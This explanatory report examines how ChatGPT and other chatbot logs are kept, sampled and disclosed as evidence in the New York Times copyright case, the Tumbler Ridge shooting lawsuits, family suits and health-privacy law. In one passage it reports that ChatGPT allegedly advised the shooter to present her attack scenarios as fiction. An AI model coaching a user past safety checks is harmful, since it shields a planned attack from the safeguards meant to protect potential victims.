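*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) discusses the three safeguards the judges relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order that keeps the material confidential. The smaller sample exposes fewer people, but those whose chats are in it still depend on de-identification and the protective order.

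On 15 December 2025, OpenAI delivered the de-identified sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat. She called it "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). OpenAI delivered a second version on 22 January. The News Plaintiffs complain that it still hides their own names and web domains, which they need to search for.

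Lighter redaction leaves more of each person's story in place. Suppose a user writes that she teaches at the only school in a small island town, that her son has a rare blood disease, and that she is planning to leave her husband, who runs the ferry. The message contains no name, address or account number, so a tool that looks for those would change nothing. Anyone from the town would recognise her, and a stranger could probably find her with a few web searches. If only one chat in 10,000 contained a description like this, the sample would include 2,000 such chats.

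Removing mentions of the school, the disease and the ferry would protect her better. In a copyright case, little of use would be lost, because the evidence is the newspaper text. But in a medical incident, removing the disease could hide the reason a normal dose was dangerous.

Nobody has published a test of how many people a reader could identify in the 20 million chats, and Anderson Kill says it is unclear how well the process works. The protective order is therefore the main protection for someone like the teacher. It limits who can read her story and lets the court punish a leak, but punishment would not make the story private again.

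### Another 88 million chats

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the chats as anonymous and "recently discovered". They report that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential conference.

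The total matches the combined size of two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had compiled for its own tests of copying. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had assembled and already de-identified the larger one by June 2023. OpenAI opposed its release partly on privacy grounds. In May 2026, OpenAI said the newspapers had been able to inspect this collection since April 2025. If so, they had access to 78 million chats throughout the dispute over 20 million.

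In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI and to bar it from relying on the 20 million chats. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and replaced about a tenth of the agreed sample. They say it replaced more than a million chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up news pages on the web.

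OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The sanctions motion still appears to be pending. The main question, whether the training was lawful, is also pending, and Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on it on 6 November.

Few people harmed by a chatbot could afford to fight for logs this way. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies.

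### What 20 million chats can show

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all chats, a random sample of n chats should contain about n × p examples. The chance of finding none is roughly e^(−np). The table shows both values for a behaviour that occurs in one chat in a million.

| Chats in the sample | Expected examples | Chance of finding none | Typical random error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
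| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 20 million | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 22% |
| 120 million | 120 | practically zero | 9% |

A sample of one million chats would have been too small, since it could easily have contained no examples of the behaviour. Giving the newspapers the 120 million chats they wanted, instead of the 20 million they got, would have exposed six times as many conversations and made the estimate about two and a half times as precise.

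OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's brief of 23 October. That is close to the count in the example and works out to 1.2 per million chats, or between 0.8 and 1.8 allowing for chance. OpenAI presents this as proof that copying is rare, though at the same rate ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 copies. On the privacy side, OpenAI handed over about 830,000 chats for each copy its expert found.

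These error margins assume that the sample is representative, and a larger sample does not correct a bias. If users delete a tenth of all chats, and copying is ten times as common in deleted chats as in the rest, the true rate would be about 2.3 per million, nearly double the sample's rate. Wang's worry about the paywall user was therefore reasonable, though the public record does not show whether such users are common.

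A sample could also help explain an injury like the one in the dosage example. If the code that writes memory notes dropped a decimal point in one chat in a million, the sample might contain about 20 cases, provided the logs included the notes and the redaction tool had left the figures intact. Investigators would then know that the fault lay in the system and that other users were at risk.

But the sample would almost certainly not contain the conversation investigators were looking into. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats, so the chance that a sample of 20 million includes any particular one is at most 1 in 500. The chance that it includes all five of the user's sessions is about 1 in 31 trillion. Even if the day 9 session were there, de-identification would have removed the name investigators need to find it and link it to the other four. They would need the user's own log to learn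 what the assistant told this user.

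## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and access to a user's chats

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content and had not told the police. The lawsuits over the shooting depend on one person's chats with ChatGPT, whereas the copyright case called for a sample of millions of chats.

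Public debate about the case has conflated three questions: whether a record existed, whether a person at OpenAI reviewed it, and whether anyone outside the company could or should have received it.

### What OpenAI had before the shooting

OpenAI confirmed the ban after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company's fullest account is a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer her, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

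She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

| | Banned account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Did a record exist before the shooting? | Yes | Yes |
| Had a person at OpenAI reviewed it? | Yes, around June 2025 | Apparently not |
| Had OpenAI told the police? | No | No |

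Between 225 and 254 days passed from the ban to the shooting, depending on which day in June the ban occurred. A provider that deleted chats after 30 days, or even after the six months in the EU's AI Act, could have lost the conversations that its reviewers had read. OpenAI was also under the copyright court's preservation order that June, so it would have had to keep these chats even if the shooter had deleted them. Investigators sometimes need identifying details, as OpenAI did when it found her second account through her name, which a de-identified log would not have contained.

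Accounts of the human review are disputed. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia alleges the reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and OpenAI's leadership refused. No court has tested the claim. The chats alone can't settle it, because they contain only what the reviewers could have read. An investigator would also need the access log, the reviewers' notes and the messages in which someone made the decision.

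OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company will consider one, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today.

The 26 February letter dates work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI had both the record and a standard that would have led to a referral, but did not apply the standard to the record. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change might have caught the case, but it would also require the company to keep files on everyone it has banned for violent content, most of whom will never hurt anybody.

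### Who has obtained the chats since

On 21 September, Attorney General Niki Sharma announced British Columbia's own lawsuit in California and said OpenAI had refused the province's request for the conversations. Weichel quotes her as saying that "we should all be asking them why". Teachers, students and the school's principal had sued in California on 2 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims.

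OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, partly because many witnesses and records are there. The police, medical and school records are in the province, but OpenAI holds the records of what it knew. Sharma says the province sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

Journalists got parts of the chats before the public did. The magazine Mother Jones described conversations in September and November, citing unnamed sources. By early November the parties were arguing in court over whether the logs should stay sealed.

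On 3 December, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chats, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The chats are due to become public on 8 December, except for those about making weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs had also asked her to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

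OpenAI gave three grounds for secrecy, and Corley rejected them all:

- The RCMP is still investigating. But neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.
- British Columbia's privacy law protects the user's information. Corley called this reference vague and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest.
- The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, restricts what providers may disclose of their users' messages. OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

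The user is dead, and anyone else she wrote about may not know that the logs mention them. Anyone will be able to read her conversations under her real name, whereas a protective order limits who can read the 20 million chats in the copyright case. The families have a strong claim to the evidence, but they could have used it in court without publishing all of it. The argument for publication is instead that the public should be able to judge how ChatGPT behaved.

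### Whether companies should have to report threats

Neither the United States nor Canada has a general law that requires a chatbot company to report a user who talks about violence. But Canada's federal privacy law permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, and the US Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for danger of death or serious injury. These exceptions suit an imminent attack better than a vague threat, which is harder for a reviewer to judge.

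The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent even without such a law. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The best-known precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. That duty rests on a professional relationship with an individual patient, which a chatbot company does not have with its users, though it may know more about some of them than any therapist does.

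The case for a reporting duty is strongest when a person has already read the chats and found them alarming. The company has already intruded on the user's privacy by then, and a referral could lead someone with the power to act to do so. Banning the account does not protect potential victims if the user opens another one. A legal duty would also take the decision away from managers who may worry about bad publicity.

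False alarms are the main drawback, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. Its automated system flags 80 of the 100, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then decide whom to report. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones, the system would still flag far more harmless users than attackers.

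| Reviewers' standard | Attackers reported | Others reported | Others per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Loose | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |

Under the looser standard, the police identify 20 more attackers but also visit 4,000 more people who had no plan, or 200 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept 200 unnecessary visits to prevent one school shooting, but some of those visits would be to people in a mental health crisis, for whom armed officers at the door can be dangerous. The police also have to find the 60 real cases among more than 5,000 reports.

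A reporting duty may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts they would never act on may tell a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell a person. If they expect a report, they may tell nobody, and the chatbot can't direct them to a crisis line. A careful attacker could switch to a model running on a home computer, where no company keeps a log. But many American therapists have worked under duties to warn for decades, and people still confide in them. We don't know how far this applies to a service whose staff have never met the user.

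Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects that a low threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also expects the same standard to spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to the police each year.

If OpenAI had published the criteria, outsiders could have objected before the shooting to its insistence that a threat be imminent. The yearly totals would be less useful alone, because outsiders could not tell how many reports were false alarms unless the police published what they found.

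### What Canada has changed so far

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, accepts that companies should sometimes disclose a threat but has not specified when. In March he called for protection from imminent harm with "appropriate thresholds", Global News reported. In May he described companies' duty to disclose risks as a separate issue that Parliament might take up, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026).

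*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026) announced the results of an investigation that the federal commissioner conducted with his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec. The investigation began long before the shooting and concerned the data used to develop ChatGPT and people's control over their own information. OpenAI agreed to adopt a formal retention policy and make its data exports easier to use. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*, it also agreed to warn people who use ChatGPT without signing in that someone may review their chats.

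The main proposal for new law is House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when large chatbot and social media services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025 because the danger need not be imminent. But the guidelines would not require services to notify the RCMP. Sharma said the bill fell short of what her province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

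Under the bill, companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content, but section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and to direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. Software would have to check every conversation for such statements. It could do this while the user is typing, without storing the text or showing it to an employee, so this requirement need not increase the number of private chats that companies keep. But the check would be easy to evade. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT had advised the attacker to present her shooting scenarios as fiction.

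The bill has different record-keeping rules for social media and chatbots. A social media company that takes down content inciting violence would have to preserve it for a year and then destroy it, unless another legal order applied. A year would have covered the time between the ban and the shooting. The part on chatbots has no such rule, although all the services would have to keep the records needed to check their compliance. A similar rule for chatbots, limited to conversations that led to a ban, would preserve the most important evidence without affecting other users' chats.

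*Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an advocacy article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will distort how companies mediate between their users and the police. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill may affect. A binding duty to report would raise that issue more sharply than guidelines do, because the state would be ordering companies to pass private conversations to the police.

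### When a family asks for a dead user's chats

Bereaved relatives' access to a dead person's chats depends heavily on whether they can get into that person's phone or computer. Matthew and Maria Raine found their 16-year-old son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after he died by suicide in April 2025. They printed more than 3,000 pages and quoted from them when they sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI answered that the excerpts lacked context and filed the transcripts with the court under seal. Both sides had the transcripts, so they could argue about what the chats meant.

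The family of Suzanne Adams was in a weaker position. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, parts of which he had posted online. In a complaint filed in December 2025, Adams's estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. The estate argues that under OpenAI's terms the chats belonged to Soelberg and therefore passed to his estate when he died.

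That argument's success may depend on whether the law treats a chat as a message or as another kind of digital file. Most American states have adopted a uniform law on digital property that usually lets an executor read a dead person's messages only if that person had agreed, for example in a will or an account setting. The executor can get other digital files on request unless the person had forbidden it or a court decides otherwise.

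The uniform law's concept of a protected message comes from the Stored Communications Act. If other courts also doubt that the Act covers ChatGPT, executors will find it easier to treat chats as ordinary files. Living users would lose some protection too, because the Act also limits what a provider may give the police without a warrant.

Executors should not automatically get all of a dead user's chats. A teenager may have told a chatbot about their sexuality or a pregnancy that they hid from their parents, and a wife may have described violence by the husband who is now her executor. A company could ask each user to choose who may read their chats after death, as Google and Apple already do for other data. If the user made no choice and the family suspects that the chatbot contributed to the death, a court could appoint someone neutral to read the log and release the relevant parts. This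 would work only if the company had kept the log.

### Chats as evidence, and the case for a privilege

Chats increasingly appear as evidence in American civil and criminal cases that do not concern the chatbot's own conduct. The OECD's machine-written entry *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* classifies this trend as an AI incident in itself because it harms users' privacy. In October 2025, for instance, federal prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting a blaze that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

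Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI need a legal privilege like those for talks with a doctor, lawyer or therapist. A privilege lets a person keep a confidential communication out of court even if it is relevant. The US Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It reasoned that patients will not speak openly without confidentiality, so if courts could demand the evidence, much of it would never exist. The same may be true of conversations with a chatbot. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, observes that people use general chat systems as therapists, medical advisers and confidants. Many of these users cannot afford a human therapist or medical adviser.

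Courts have not extended the existing privileges this far. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan held that a fraud defendant could not withhold his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the user had no good reason to expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy. The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material under the separate rule that shields a party's preparations for trial. Because that rule depends on the purpose of the work, it would not protect someone who had asked a chatbot about depression.

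Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. A company that wants the benefit of having its chats treated like therapy sessions would have to limit that kind of review or place the reviewers under a professional duty of secrecy.

Defining what the privilege covers would also be difficult. The same conversation may include a recipe, a medical worry and a question about hiding money from a spouse. Zweifel-Keegan points out that rules limited to inputs and outputs could miss the hidden text that a chatbot generates or retrieves in between. That text can be just as private, and investigators need it to find the cause of an error.

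The most serious objection is that a badly drafted privilege could protect the company instead of the user. Had OpenAI been able to invoke such a privilege, it might have kept the Tumbler Ridge logs from the families. Legislators could prevent this by giving the privilege to the user alone, letting an executor waive it after death, and making an exception for cases about harm the chatbot may have caused. The therapy privilege already has some exceptions of this kind, and *Jaffee* left room for one where only disclosure can avert a serious threat.

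Even then, a privilege would only restrict what courts can demand. It would not stop a company from storing the chats, letting staff read them or losing them in a data breach, and it would not require the company to keep them for an investigation. In the dosage example, the user could waive the privilege and let an investigator read the day 9 session, but only if the provider still had it.

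## Health assistants under medical privacy rules

In the United States, the privacy rules for a medical chat depend on who runs the assistant. If a hospital offers its patients the assistant from the dosage example, the chats fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 law whose rules protect patients' information. HIPAA usually does not apply to the same conversations in a technology company's app, even when both services run on the same model.

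HIPAA applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the vendors that handle patient data for them. A company that supplies a hospital's AI assistant is such a vendor, so it must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what it may do with the data.

### What a hospital has to record

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and their vendors to "record and examine activity" in any system that holds electronic patient data. The requirement appears in *Technical safeguards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule also requires each user to have a unique name or number, and it limits access to authorised people and software programs.

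The rule does not list the fields a log must contain. The Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* describes audit logs as records of events based on applications, users and systems. In practice, complying with the rule mainly produces an access log, which helps a hospital catch an employee who looks up a neighbour's chart or a thief who uses a stolen password.

The hospital has to track access by programs, including AI assistants. For day 9, the access log might show that the assistant opened the patient's medication list at 9:14 and saved a note at 9:15. An investigator would learn that the assistant had access to the correct prescription a minute before it saved the note, but not which dose it saved, what the patient had typed or what the assistant replied. Those facts are in the activity log, which the audit rule does not clearly require, so a hospital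 could comply with the rule and still have no record of the advice.

AI agents make access logs harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate a hospital's other software. If an agent works through a nurse's account, the access log may record the agent's actions under the nurse's name.

HHS plans to update the Security Rule but has moved the expected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). In the meantime, hospitals are applying a 2003 audit rule to AI systems.

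### What the six-year rule covers

eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) requires a hospital to keep its security policies and procedures for six years, along with written records of any action or assessment that the HIPAA Security Rule requires it to document. This is narrower than the general six-year requirement to keep records that people often attribute to HIPAA. The period runs from the date the hospital created the document or the date the document was last in effect, whichever is later.

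It is unsettled whether raw access logs count as such documentation, so many hospitals keep them for six years to be safe. HIPAA also requires hospitals to document security incidents, which do not include accidental software errors. If an attacker planted the wrong dose in the assistant's memory, the hospital would need to keep a report on the attack.

The six-year rule does not cover the medical record itself. HHS's *Am I required to keep the decedent's information for 50 years* explains that the Privacy Rule, the part of HIPAA that governs use and disclosure, sets no retention period for medical records. State laws do, often five to ten years. The hospital will therefore probably keep the day 9 chat for years if it files the chat in the patient's record, but it may be free to delete the chat after 30 days if it treats it as a passing message.

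Hospitals make part of this choice in the software's settings. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that saved files in a hospital's workspace follow the workspace's own retention policy. Some vendors also set a minimum, as Anthropic does for its most capable models. (A later section covers those contracts.)

The vendor may hold the only copy of the reasoning text and tool calls. According to HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*, a vendor generally does not have to keep patient data after it stops providing the service. Its contract must require it to return or destroy the data at that point, if feasible. If the hospital switched vendors on day 60 without asking for the logs, the vendor could have destroyed them by the time the report arrived on day 75.

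### Who may read the hospital's log

A hospital can investigate its own assistant without asking the patient, because HIPAA allows the hospital to use patient data for its operations, including work on quality and safety. But the investigators may use only the minimum data necessary. The eCFR text requires the hospital to identify which staff need access and to which kinds of data. It also bars using an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify doing so.

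In the dosage example, reading the five medication chats would be easy to justify, but reading two years of chats about the patient's marriage would not. The rule is harder to apply when the cause may be in a conversation that looks unrelated. An investigator limited to the medication chats would miss a kidney problem the patient mentioned while asking about recipes. The hospital could use a search program to check all the chats for the drug and the disease, and show the investigator only the matches.

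The vendor may use the chats only as its contract allows. If 40 hospitals use the same assistant and each sees one strange dose, none of them has reason to suspect that the assistant contributed, and only the vendor could see the pattern. HIPAA lets the contract authorise the vendor to combine data from several hospitals for the hospitals' operations, but a hospital has to think to include this before the incident.

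HIPAA also allows a hospital to send patient data to several kinds of outsider without the patient's permission. The conditions are in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*:

- The maker of a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates may receive data about side effects, defects and recalls of that product.
- Public health authorities and the agencies that oversee health care may receive data for their legal duties.
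- A court may order disclosure, but the hospital may release only what the order expressly covers. For a lawyer's subpoena without a court order, the hospital generally needs assurance that someone has tried to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order.
- A coroner may receive data to determine a cause of death.

The hospital does not have to prove that the product caused the harm before reporting it. HHS's *Is a covered entity permitted to disclose protected health information* notes that hospitals usually only suspect a link at first, and waiting for certainty would deprive the FDA of useful reports. The minimum necessary rule still applies, though HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lets the hospital rely on a public official's reasonable statement of what is needed.

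The route through the product's maker works only if the FDA regulates the assistant. US law excludes some software that supports health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided the professionals can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. If the assistant is not a device, the hospital can still report the drug reaction to the FDA, because the agency regulates the drug, but the report might mention the assistant only in a remark.

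Removing the patient's identity would let the hospital share the log more widely, but HIPAA's standard method can remove evidence that investigators need. It requires the hospital to delete 18 types of identifier, including every date more precise than a year. If a case depends on what happened between day 1 and day 9, investigators need at least the order of events and the time between them. Numbering the days, as the dosage example does, would preserve both. Alternatively, the hospital can share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and account numbers but may include dates, if the recipient signs an agreement on how it will use the data.

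### What the patient can see

Patients have a right to copies of their medical records and of other records the hospital uses to make decisions about them. This right would probably cover a chat that a doctor relied on, but it might not cover the assistant's reasoning text if nobody at the hospital ever used it. The hospital normally has 30 days to respond to a request.

Patients have no comparable right to the access log. They can ask for a list of disclosures over the past six years, but the list leaves out those made for treatment, payment and the hospital's operations. It would not show which employees had read the day 9 chat. In 2011, HHS proposed a right to a report of everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record, but never adopted it.

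HIPAA gives patients no right to have their records erased, which helps investigators. A patient who finds a wrong dose can ask for a correction, and the hospital must at least attach or link the correction to the affected record, but it need not overwrite the mistake. Keeping both entries would also suit an assistant's memory, because an investigator could see the wrong dose, the corrected dose and the date of the change.

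### When the user goes straight to the company

Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that HIPAA does not cover consumer health apps. OpenAI's consumer service, now called Health in ChatGPT, can draw on a user's medical records and on data from Apple Health and Android's Health Connect. HIPAA protects a laboratory result in a hospital's files, but a copy that the patient sends to ChatGPT is subject mainly to consumer law and OpenAI's own terms.

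OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, as updated around the start of December 2026, states that the company does not offer a business associate agreement for the service. OpenAI directs hospitals and doctors to separate products that do support HIPAA compliance.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a consumer service with a separate space whose information and memories would never flow into ordinary chats. The company dropped that separation when it launched the service to US users in July. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*, more than 70% of health conversations during testing took place outside the separate space. With permission, ChatGPT can now use a person's medical data in any conversation, for example to suggest a restaurant that suits an allergy. Chats from the earlier version remain in a separate project.

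OpenAI also changed its training policy. In early November, it still promised not to train its models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November allows training on those conversations if the user's settings permit it, but continues to exclude the medical records and readings themselves.

Now that health chats no longer have a separate space, private data spreads further and incidents are harder to investigate. In the January design, a wrong dose saved in a health chat could affect only other health chats. Now it could influence a meal plan or a message that ChatGPT sends through another connected service. ChatGPT may also send updates on its own when new medical records arrive, so an incident could begin without a user prompt. The log would then have to include what triggered the update.

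OpenAI keeps the different kinds of health data for different periods:

| Data | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Records synced from a hospital or phone | Up to 30 days after the user disconnects the source |
| Ordinary chats, including health details in them | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |

In the dosage example, if the user disconnects the hospital's records on day 35, OpenAI will delete its copy by about day 65. The chats will remain, but an investigator on day 75 will not be able to see the prescription as ChatGPT received it. The hospital will still have the original, which ChatGPT cannot alter, as independent proof of the right dose. A user without connected records may lack that proof.

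HIPAA can delay an investigation even of a consumer app. Suppose the doctor who treats the injury on day 34 suspects ChatGPT. Because the FDA does not regulate Health in ChatGPT as a device, the doctor generally needs the patient's written authorisation to give OpenAI the patient's name. The doctor could send an anonymous report, but OpenAI could not use it to find the chats. Chat logs can also fail to reach doctors, as in *A Case of Bromism*, where the patient's doctors never obtained his log.

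### What consumer law adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023, the online therapy service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. The agency has also held since a 2004 case that a company needs consent before applying looser privacy terms to data it has already collected. That principle could matter for health chats that predate OpenAI's November change.

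The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers apps that can collect a person's health information from several sources, a description that fits Health in ChatGPT well. If identifiable health data gets out without the user's authorisation, the company must notify the user and the FTC. The rule does not treat bad advice as a breach or require companies to keep activity logs. When the FTC investigates a company, it can demand whatever records still exist.

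Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closest to a general privacy law for consumer health data. A company must get consent to collect or share such data unless it needs to do so to provide the service the consumer asked for. Consumers can obtain their data, find out which other companies received it, and sue over violations. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that this law and a similar one in Nevada may apply to some of the information people give it.

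The Washington law also gives consumers a right to have their data deleted, including backups and copies held by other companies. Its exceptions include security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, but none of these plainly covers an investigation into an innocent software error. If a Washington user asked for deletion on day 40, the company would normally have 45 days to comply, until day 85. OpenAI's standard schedule would remove the chats by about day 70. In the EU example, the logging duty gave the provider a reason to keep part of the record. An American consumer company has no such duty, unless a legal hold applies.

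That right is valuable to someone who regrets telling a chatbot about an abortion or an addiction, but people may delete a chat before they know it harmed them. A company could reduce this risk by asking users, when they delete a chat, whether they want to report a problem or download a copy. Users would still decide, and the company would not have to store anything longer.

### What medical device reports ask for

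If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer has to report serious incidents whether the user is a hospital patient or a consumer. In the United States, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

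Even a hospital that meets this deadline may report after the manufacturer has deleted the relevant logs. If the hospital learns of a serious injury on day 34, it has until about day 48 to tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer keeps full logs for 30 days, it will have deleted the sessions from days 1, 9 and 17 by then. The hospital would need to request a log freeze the day it learns of the injury, before finishing its report.

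The FDA's form has fields for the patient's age, sex, weight and relevant medical history, a description of the event, and the device's model and serial number. It was designed for physical products such as pumps and implants, and has no dedicated fields for prompts, tool calls or memory changes, which reach the FDA only if someone includes them in the description. In the dosage example, "the software gave an incorrect dose" would be a valid description, but it would not help anyone tell whether the cause was a typing error, a bad web page or a missing decimal point.

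The EU's rules for medical devices set nearly the same deadlines as the AI Act, except that the shortest, two days, applies to a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer has a similar duty to investigate and preserve the evidence. The manufacturer also reports similar incidents on the European form, which can show whether other patients are at risk.

Both systems protect patients by keeping their names out of the reports. An American hospital uses a code or initials so that it can find the case again, and the FDA removes private details before it publishes a report. This works because the hospital keeps the medical record and the regulator receives only a short account. An investigator who needs more detail can use the code to ask the hospital for it.

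AI incident reports could use the same arrangement, with the company holding the chats and the regulator holding a coded summary. But the code is useful only as long as the underlying log exists. Investigators may be able to examine a physical device, such as a pump, months after an incident. A chat assistant may be running a new model by then, so the log is often the best remaining evidence of what went wrong.

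Most consumer chatbots stay outside these rules because their makers do not present them as devices. OpenAI states that Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People harmed by such a service can still send the FDA a voluntary report or go to court. *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (CBS News, 2026) links to the network's coverage of a man who is suing OpenAI over alleged bad medical advice.

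### Europe's model for studying health records

The EU is building a system that lets outsiders analyse health records without taking them away. Its legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space. The regulation distinguishes between primary use, meaning a patient's own care, and secondary use. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* lists research, patient safety and regulatory activities among the secondary uses.

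A researcher or public body applies to a national health data access body and explains why it needs the data. If the access body approves, it issues a permit that specifies the data, the purpose and the period of use. The applicant gets anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise, the applicant gets records with codes in place of names and may not try to identify anyone.

The applicant then analyzes the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system, and can take out only results that contain no personal data, such as totals. The environment logs who did what, and its operator must keep the access logs for at least a year. Patients may opt out of secondary use, although countries can override the opt-out for certain purposes in the public interest.

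This model would suit an investigator who wants to know how many people a fault affected. If a regulator suspected that an update had made the assistant drop decimal points, it could run a program inside the environment to compare each patient's prescription with the dose in the assistant's memory. The regulator might find that 31 of 40,000 saved doses were ten times too high, and that all 31 were saved after the update. This would be strong evidence of a system factor, and nobody outside the environment would learn which patients were involved.

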